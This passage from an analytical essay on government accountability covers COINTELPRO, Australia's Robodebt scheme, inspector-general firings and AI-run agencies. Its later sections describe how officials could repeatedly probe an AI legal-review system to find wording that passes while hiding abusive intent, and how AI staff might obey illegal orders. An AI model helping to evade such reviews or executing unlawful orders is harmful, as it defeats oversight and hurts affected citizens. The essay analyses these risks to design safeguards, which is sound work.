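On November 14 a federal judge ruled that Cox's dismissal had been illegal, because the department had to follow its own regulation. Bork had canceled that regulation three days after the firing and brought back a nearly identical one within three weeks. The judge called this a ruse. He did not reinstate Cox, who had not asked to return.

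The case also partly supports the argument for unified control, because Nixon had given the order himself and everyone knew whom to blame. But clear blame helped only because Congress and the courts could act on it. In his letter to Bork, Nixon (1973) wrote that he expected the Justice Department to continue the investigation "with full vigor". The department would have been investigating a man who had just removed its two most senior officials.

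### Hoover's FBI: a large staff that went along

Nixon's order became public within hours, but J. Edgar Hoover's covert programs at the FBI stayed secret for years. From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran operations against domestic political groups under the name COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church later investigated them. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) calls the name a misnomer for covert action at home and lists five targeted groups. According to Time, the FBI also spent more than two decades looking for communist influence in the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and found none.

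The committee's main report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), found that intelligence agencies had investigated many Americans who were not suspected of a crime. They had also regularly collected personal and political information that served no legitimate government interest. Many employees took part, yet the programs continued for 15 years without being exposed or stopped. A large human staff protects people only if some of its members think an order is wrong and have somewhere safe to report it.

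Outsiders exposed the programs. In March 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent files to newspapers. Within the year, Hoover declared the centralized program over. Lawsuits, including one by the television reporter Carl Stern, brought out more documents, according to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*. A newspaper exposé then helped lead to the Church Committee, which the Senate created in January 1975. The executive branch had set up the FBI's intelligence structure in 1936, and although Congress had the power to investigate it, 39 years passed before it made a substantial inquiry, according to the committee's staff in *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

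Hoover's superiors did no better at controlling him, although on paper the line of authority was clear. He reported to the attorney general, who reported to the president. Some presidents asked the FBI for political information themselves, so part of its conduct was obedience rather than drift. A defender of unified control could rightly say that presidents failed to use authority they already had, but an agency's design has to work even when the person in charge prefers not to supervise it.

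### Robodebt: how a formula created false debts

Robodebt is the closest of the four cases to the invented benefits agency. Australia's Department of Human Services used software to look for people who had received too much in benefits because they had reported too little income. The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight (two-week period), but employers' tax reports might give only a total for the year. The software therefore assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight of the period the employer reported:

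**assumed fortnightly income = reported pay ÷ number of fortnights in the reported period**

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and then receives benefits of A$500 a fortnight. She truthfully reports that she now earns nothing. For simplicity, suppose recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing any benefits, then lose 50 cents for every extra dollar. Her former employer reports A$26,000 for the year without giving exact dates.

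1. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and gets A$1,000.
2. It assigns A$1,000 to each of the 13 fortnights when she received benefits and earned nothing.
3. Since A$1,000 is A$900 over the limit, it concludes that she received A$450 too much each fortnight.
4. Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850. The department adds a 10 percent penalty of A$585 and demands A$6,435.

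She owes nothing, but the department demands back nearly all of the A$6,500 she received. If her employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have spread her pay over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt.

In practice, a debt could be almost entirely wrong. When officials recalculated one woman's debt, they found she had been overpaid by only A$1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which argued her case.

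The formula was supposed to apply when people did not explain a mismatch, but many never got the chance. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme describes the process in its overview, published by the Tasmanian Times as *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses, and only about 40 percent of people in the 2015 pilots made contact. It deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. Recipients had to explain earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some people correctly confirmed their yearly total, and the software then averaged it and charged them anyway.

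Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They chose the most suspicious ones, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken officers more than 43 years at the old pace. Automation removed the limit that the staff shortage had placed on how many people the department could pursue, as well as the review by officers that had caught mistakes.

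The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average claim was about A$4,100. The New Daily (2026) reported that some people went without food or took their own lives.

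### Why the warnings failed

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, questioned whether averaging was legal. The department also received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a legal magazine. A briefing for ministers in February 2015 stated that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan and consider the necessary legislation. By March 3 the draft for Cabinet no longer mentioned legal risks and stated that no new law was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on March 25.

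Some officials objected to the robodebt scheme, but they could only warn their managers, not make them stop. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who raised concerns in 2014 about the lack of testing. Other officials said they felt silenced, and some left the public service.

The Royal Commission also criticized how far public servants had gone to please ministers who wanted savings. The agency drifted from the law because officials were too eager to carry out a policy, whereas drift is usually explained by staff resisting a policy. Giving ministers more control over those officials would probably not have helped. An honest account of the law might have, but the officials who wrote the Cabinet paper left it out.

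Outside bodies did little better. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman's investigation. It made the same finding against Mark Withnell, a manager involved in designing the scheme, for intentionally misleading officials preparing the Cabinet submission. The commission cleared four other people, including Morrison and the former department head Kathryn Campbell. It sent no cases to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

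Recipients who appealed to a tribunal sometimes won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention. If nobody outside the case reads a ruling, it may save one person from a false debt but leave hundreds of thousands of others to bring their own appeals.

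In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. Two months later the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging. It canceled the debts in 2020, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologized that June. A Senate committee called for a Royal Commission, with government senators dissenting, but Australia got one only after a different party won the 2022 election. This supports the view that partisan opponents can be useful overseers, though in this case they had to win power first.

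Compensation took even longer. In June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court set aside an earlier settlement of A$112 million because of evidence from the Royal Commission and approved a new one that adds A$548.5 million. The New Daily puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, while the entire budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

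### Do more overseers have more influence?

Several bodies oversaw Robodebt, and none stopped it for years. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* tests a related question, whether US agencies are more responsive to Congress when more congressional committees watch them. In 2007 and 2008 Clinton and colleagues asked federal executives how much influence the White House and congressional committees each had over their agency's policies. They subtracted the committees' rating from the White House's to get a score from −4, where Congress dominates, to +4, where the White House does. They also asked how many committees actively oversaw the agency.

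Agencies overseen by more congressional committees tended to be influenced less by Congress relative to the president. Across 95 agencies, moving from one or two committees to three or four was associated with a 0.22 shift toward the White House in the relative influence score, nearly a third of a standard deviation. This held after the researchers accounted for an agency's ideology, the number of policy areas it handled and its importance to President Bush's agenda. Among executives in the same agency, those who reported more committees also reported more relative influence for the president, but the shift was about a third as large.

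The researchers checked whether committees gather around agencies that the president already dominates, and found that executives who reported growing White House involvement did not report more active committees. They also examined whether committees lost influence because they disagreed or because they struggled to coordinate. At 25 of 30 agencies, at least one committee was more liberal than the agency's staff and at least one was more conservative, so almost any change would have displeased someone. But the number of committees still mattered after the researchers accounted for disagreement, while disagreement had no clear effect of its own. The researchers consider this evidence weak, but it fits Gailmard's theory that overseers wait for one another to do the work.

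The study covers one Congress, when Democrats controlled both chambers and a Republican was president. Only a third of the executives responded, and their answers are perceptions. The questions were about influence over policy, so the study does not show whether more committees catch more abuses. Ten committees might notice a scandal even if they are bad at steering an agency. Executives at independent commissions reported far more congressional influence than those at other agencies did, but the survey predates *Trump v. Slaughter*, which made commissioners easier to fire.

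A single committee can also influence agencies. *Congress in the Administrative State*, a law review article, finds that oversight hearings significantly affect what agencies do. That influence depends on committees holding hearings. MacDonald (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, studied hearings of the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 1969 to 2018 and found that oversight fell substantially from the late 1980s, with less attention to what officials were doing. If other committees followed the same pattern, Congress may have done too little oversight even though it had enough committees to do it.

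### Abuses and refusals that left no record

The four cases are a biased sample, because each became famous when something went badly wrong. Suppose officials receive 100 unlawful orders. They quietly talk their superiors out of 60 and carry out 40, of which ten later become public. Someone who studied only those ten would conclude that officials never stop abuse, although they stopped 60 of the 100 orders.

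The record of investigators and courts has the opposite bias, which makes outside oversight look more reliable than it is. People know about COINTELPRO because burglars, reporters and senators exposed it. A similar program that nobody discovered would not appear in a list of cases.

Successful unified control is also rarely recorded. If a minister had read the February 2015 briefing and dropped Robodebt, hardly anyone would have heard of it. Presidents and ministers may correct drifting agencies by telephone every week without any commission reporting on it. The cases can therefore show how a safeguard works or fails, but not how often.

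### What would change with AI staff

In South Korea, an obedient AI force might have sealed the parliament building before enough legislators arrived to vote down martial law. Their right to end it would have helped only if they could get inside and the machines then obeyed the vote. A system trained to follow the law would need to let legislators in before any vote took place.

A model cannot resign in public as Richardson did, and a president could keep asking a model that refused. If the model complied with an illegal order 2 percent of the time and each attempt were independent, the chance of it complying at least once in 50 attempts would be about 64 percent. Designers could limit repeated attempts and automatically report each refusal to someone outside the president's control. That would preserve the most useful effect of the 1973 refusals, which was to alert people who could act.

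An AI-run FBI could leave better records than Hoover's did, if outsiders held copies of its logs, but investigators would have fewer employees to question. The Church Committee heard from 800 witnesses. If ten technicians ran a similar program, investigators might have only those ten to ask, and each would have a reason to protect the others.

Of these cases, Robodebt needs the least adaptation to apply to AI-run agencies, since simple software already did the caseworkers' job. A modern AI system might notice that a student's casual earnings varied but still use the average if officials told it to. The department could have exposed the problem early by running its formula on files that officers had already reviewed by hand and comparing the results. The Royal Commission recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and it asked the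 government to consider a body with the power to audit such systems. An auditor with direct access would not have to rely on officials' explanations of how a system worked. But it would still need officials to be honest about their legal advice, just as the Ombudsman needed them to be honest about the 2014 warning.

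## Whether written checks survive a hostile successor

The officials behind Robodebt got the Australian Cabinet to approve their plan by leaving the legal problem out of their submission. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) worries about a leader who does something similar repeatedly, using software that shows which version will be approved. Such a leader is a *hostile successor*, someone who inherits government systems and uses them to weaken the limits on power.

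### How a leader could learn what passes

A language model's output is uncertain, so an agency can't defend a decision just by pointing to a score. It needs rules for what to do at each score. Suppose software at the benefits agency scores every proposed suspension from 0 to 100 for compliance with the law. Suspensions that score above 80 pass, the software flags those below 40, and a lawyer reads the rest.

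Having lawyers read every proposal in the middle band works for 10,000 proposals a year. If 30 percent fall in that band, lawyers read 3,000. At 200,000 proposals they would have to read 60,000, so the agency narrows the band and writes standard reasons for common cases. Growth therefore pushes agencies toward fixed, repeatable rules.

Peterson calls the resulting boundary between passing and flagged actions the *alignment surface*. It helps overseers catch open abuse. For example, if a president orders the agency to suspend everyone in forty counties that voted against him, the software flags the order and keeps a record that a judge can read.

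A hostile successor would have more success with orders whose legality is open to dispute. His staff might replace the list of counties with "recipients whose mail came back undelivered". The software would flag this too, because returned mail is poor evidence of fraud. But if they added a condition that the recipient has moved twice in two years and cited a report on identity theft, the order could pass, even though most of the people it affected would be young renters in cities that voted for the other party.

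Peterson calls this "within-form" erosion. Human officials read the rules differently, but a fixed test gives more consistent answers, and wording that passes in one office may also pass in another. Peterson acknowledges that any standard procedure can be learned this way, but general-purpose AI can extend the same kind of test to many more decisions. He expects less danger where AI only advises, or where political officials can't see how the review responds to their drafts.

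### A formula for hidden erosion

Peterson's formula gives the chance that a hostile successor, once in office, succeeds with at least one such move:

**p = 1 − exp(−(m + h × x × s))**

Here *x* is the scale of AI review, meaning the share of official decisions that pass through it, and *s* is how standardized the review is, from 0 to 1. The term *m* is the baseline vulnerability without any AI review, and *h* is the strength of the joint effect of scale and standardization. The notation exp(−*y*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*y*.

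With the invented values *m* = 0.05, *h* = 2 and *s* = 0.5, *h* × *s* is 1 and the sum in the brackets is 0.05 + *x*.

- With no AI review, the chance is about 5 percent.
- At *x* = 0.2, the sum is 0.25 and the chance is about 22 percent.
- At *x* = 0.5, the sum is 0.55 and the chance is about 42 percent.

A government that would accept a risk of at most 25 percent would reach that limit near *x* = 0.24. An expansion from 20 to 25 percent of decisions would therefore cross it, though the change might look routine to everyone who approved it. These risks assume that a hostile successor takes office, so multiplying them by the chance of that happening gives the overall risk. If that chance is one in ten, the 42 percent becomes about 4 percent.

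Peterson's argument is theoretical. Nobody has measured *m*, *h* or *s* for a real government, and he assumes that the risk rises with scale rather than showing it. He does offer testable predictions. For example, after a change of government, contested actions that pass every procedure should be more common where AI review is broad and insiders get quick feedback.

The formula also treats openings in different parts of the government as independent. Peterson thinks this may understate the danger, because agencies often share software and a trick that works on one system may work on others.

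### Why standardization can help and then hurt

A hostile successor can also break the law openly and hope that nobody stops him. Better records make this harder, so standardization reduces the risk of open abuse while increasing the other risk. If *F* is the chance that open abuse succeeds, the chance that at least one method succeeds is 1 − (1 − *F*) × exp(−(*m* + *h* × *x* × *s*)).

For illustration, suppose open abuse succeeds 60 percent of the time without any standardization, and that this chance falls quickly at first and then more slowly (*F* = 0.6 × exp(−3*s*)). With *x* at 0.5 and the other values as before, the risks are:

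| Standardization (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Hidden erosion succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 30% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 42% | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 65% | 66% |

The first standard rules stop blatant violations. Later rules have few of these left to stop, but they still make the review more predictable. Total risk is lowest when *s* is about 0.29. If AI reviewed only a tenth of decisions, total risk would be lowest when *s* is about 0.75, so a small system can be standardized much further than a large one before more standardization increases the risk.

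The best objection is that clearer rules leave fewer disputed cases to exploit. If Congress defined "imminent loss from fraud" as a documented false statement by the recipient, the order about undelivered mail would fail however often the president's staff rewrote it. Peterson accepts that the rise in risk could disappear if rules removed ambiguity fast enough. I think the objection is strong for benefits, where a statute can specify the evidence an agency needs, but weaker for decisions about whom to investigate.

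In Peterson's model, records that help outsiders trace decisions always lower the risk, while answers that insiders can predict always raise it. Reforms usually bring both, but an agency could keep a full log for auditors without giving political appointees unlimited chances to test a draft.

He proposes three safeguards. The first limits how many drafts officials can submit. The second separates the people who test orders from those who carry them out, so that a president's staff can't easily turn test results into a working order. The third speeds up appeals and reversals. Suppose each draft has a 1 percent chance of passing and being harmful, and half of those harmful orders last long enough to matter. With fifty drafts, the chance that at least one harmful order lasts that long is about 22 percent. With ten drafts, it is about 5 percent. If faster appeals and reversals meant that only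 a quarter of harmful orders lasted long enough to matter, the chance with fifty drafts would be about 12 percent.

In the formula, safeguards lower *m* and *h*. Halving *h* in the first example would cut the risk at *x* = 0.5 from 42 to 26 percent, and the risk would reach 25 percent at about *x* = 0.48 instead of *x* = 0.24. But limits on feedback also hurt honest officials, who need to know why an order failed so they can fix it.

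These protections may be hard to add later. Suppose a recession pushes the agency to expand AI review to half its decisions. A later government, worried about abuse, cuts that share, *s*, from 0.5 to 0.3, which lowers the risk of hidden erosion from 42 to 30 percent. Lowering the risk below 25 percent would require cutting *s* to about 0.24, but each further cut means rebuilding more of a system that pays people every day. Peterson shows that even a well-meaning government may stop too early.

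### Caputo's case for AI that helps overseers

Caputo hopes that the same kind of records and tests will make agencies easier to control. He thinks AI could make it easier for courts and Congress to check the substance of complex decisions as well as the procedures.

He suggests a tool that holds the full record of every major rule and answers questions from congressional staff. Staff could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate, which alternatives the agency considered, and how the result would change under different assumptions. The Government Accountability Office and other offices that work for Congress could maintain the tool. In the benefits case, staff could ask whom the new order affects and what evidence supports treating them as likely frauds.

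Courts might gain even more, because a judge who orders a correction to a shared model changes every later decision the model makes. Caputo also proposes "deference to audit", under which judges would rely less on an agency's claim to expertise and more on proof that it had audited its AI against set standards. One audit could support many decisions, so oversight costs would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

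Caputo accepts that legislators who would rather blame an agency than supervise it won't use the tool. He also notes that agencies control most of the records Congress relies on and would run the chatbots that explain proposed rules to the public. An agency could slant those explanations without lying. Caputo would require balanced explanations, with samples checked by either an independent expert body or the White House office that reviews regulations. The independent body is the better choice, because the White House office answers to the president whose policies the chatbots are explaining.

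### Who gets to see the failed drafts?

Both scholars want agencies to keep good records, but they disagree about who will learn more from them. Caputo assumes that overseers can get a reasonably complete record and the tools to question it. Peterson assumes that a president's staff can submit draft after draft and see the answers, while outsiders have slower and poorer access.

In the benefits example, a committee with Caputo's tool would find an order about fraud, a report on identity theft and a passing score. It might notice that the order mostly affects young renters. It would learn about the forty counties only if it could also see the rejected drafts. Caputo's proposed dossier would track changes to the AI system, but Congress would also need to require a log of rejected drafts. A president would probably object that drafts are confidential advice. An inspector or a judge could hold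 the drafts under seal and release them if a pattern suggested abuse.

The dossier could also help a hostile successor. Caputo wants agencies to document weaknesses that they found in testing and could not fix. Judges need to know about these, but the successor would inherit the same list. And if judges defer to an audited system, they might also defer to an order designed to pass its tests. Judges could reduce this problem by accepting the audit as evidence that the software works as described, while deciding for themselves whether each order is lawful.

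I find Peterson more convincing about a leader who acts in bad faith, and Caputo more convincing about ordinary government, where overseers mostly fail because they lack time and expertise. Caputo's tools would also help against a bad-faith leader if they had access that the leader couldn't cut off.

### The inspectors general Trump fired in 2025

Inspectors general have that access because they work inside agencies, but presidents can fire them. In 2020 Trump removed two, saying he had lost confidence in them. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to give it advance notice and reasons, according to The Washington Times (2025). Presidents could still remove an inspector, but they had to wait 30 days and explain the particular case.

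On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without doing either. The Independent's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* (2025) reports that each got the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and that Trump fired all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general. Agency heads then cut off the fired inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

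Eight of them sued. The government argued that the president could fire them without cause or delay. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that President Trump had violated the Inspector General Act and that "[t]hat much is obvious," but she refused to reinstate them. As CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* explains, she reasoned that the president could give Congress proper notice and remove them again 30 days later, and that they had not shown irreparable harm.

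By then Trump had nominated replacements at five of the eight agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one. The top Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee had asked him for the missing notice and reasons, and Reyes noted that he had not replied.

Trump fired Mark Lee Greenblatt, the Interior Department's inspector general, who did not join the lawsuit. Greenblatt told Government Executive (2025) that the court's acknowledgment of the violation mattered. But the acknowledgment did not restore anyone's access to files. Reyes also put off the remaining claims, which include back pay, until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. The Clearinghouse's July 2026 docket update still listed the case as ongoing.

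These events show that a president can break a law protecting inspectors and keep the practical benefit. They do not show that Trump fired the inspectors to hide anything, and the inspectors' offices still exist. At an AI-run agency, the 30 days' notice could matter a great deal, because an inspector could use that time to copy the logs and brief Congress, which she could not do if she lost network access the day she was fired.

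### What *Slaughter* leaves protected

*Slaughter* lets presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. It did not settle whether Congress can still require a president to give notice and reasons before removing an inspector general. If Congress allowed removal only for misconduct, a president would probably argue that *Slaughter* forbids that limit. Inspectors could reply that they investigate and report rather than make or enforce rules, but they still work inside the executive branch.

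Lower-ranking staff have more protection for now. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court did not address civil-service protections or "inferior officers", who rank below agency heads. The Court also left open whether judges on specialized bodies such as the Tax Court can keep their protection.

Lower courts have since enforced some of these protections. On July 2, 2026, three days after *Slaughter*, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for 19 intelligence officers whom the administration wanted to fire for their work on diversity programs. Blaze News' *No slaughter for the CIA's DEI office — yet* (2026) reports that the agencies must let the officers appeal and, in some cases, seek reassignment. The dissenting judge thought Congress had given intelligence directors "unfettered discretion" over such firings.

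On October 26 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor in Manhattan and the daughter of a former FBI director. The department had given no reason for firing her and argued, partly on the basis of *Slaughter*, that presidents can remove prosecutors at will. Furman replied that *Slaughter* does not apply to inferior officers, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ 'unlawfully' fired Maurene Comey*, which also reports that the department will appeal.

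Comey won her case after 15 months. By then she had another job, so Furman reinstated her only formally, with back pay up to December 2025, as CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports. A technician at the benefits agency who was fired for refusing to enter an illegal instruction might win a similar case, but long after someone else had entered the instruction.

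An administration can also remove protection from dismissal before it fires anyone. Caputo notes that a presidential order in June 2026 put into effect the plan to make some career officials fireable at will. If that plan covered the benefits agency's testers, their independence would depend on the president choosing not to have them fired.

### Checks inside and outside the executive branch

Inside overseers usually have better access to an AI system, while outside ones are harder for a president to remove.

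| Check | How it gets information | What a hostile president could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Reads the agency's files and logs directly | Fire the inspector |
| Career testers and technicians | Work with the system every day | Fire them and risk a lawsuit, or move their posts into a less protected category |
| Offices that work for Congress | Request records, or receive reports that a statute requires | Withhold records; ask allies in Congress to cut the budget |
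| Courts | Receive evidence after someone sues | Delay, appeal or defy an order |
| Outside auditors | Depend on access terms in a law or contract | Cancel the contract, if the agency controls it |

Suppose an inspector general would find a hidden abuse 80 percent of the time, and an office that works for Congress only 40 percent of the time because it sees less. Under an ordinary president, the inspector is the better check. If a hostile successor has an even chance of removing the inspector first, her chance of finding the abuse falls to 40 percent. If he has a one in ten chance of shutting out the congressional office, its chance falls only to 36 percent. Together they would find the abuse about 62 percent of the time if their chances were independent. They may not be, because a president willing to fire inspectors would probably withhold records from Congress as well.

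O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether oversight bodies can have both enough insight into the executive branch and enough independence from the president. A partial answer is to arrange outside access before a hostile successor takes office. A statute could require the benefits agency to deposit with the Government Accountability Office each version of its model, its instructions and its logs, including rejected drafts. A later president could stop the deposits, but the office would keep the earlier ones, and inspectors he had fired could tell Congress where to look in them.

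The president might ignore that statute too, as Trump ignored the notice requirement in 2025. Congress could make such defiance less useful by providing that the system's authority to suspend payments ends automatically if the deposits stop. Payments would then continue unless a caseworker suspended them. A recipient whom the system cut off after that date could sue on the ground that it no longer had the authority to do so, without proving why the president wanted her payments stopped.
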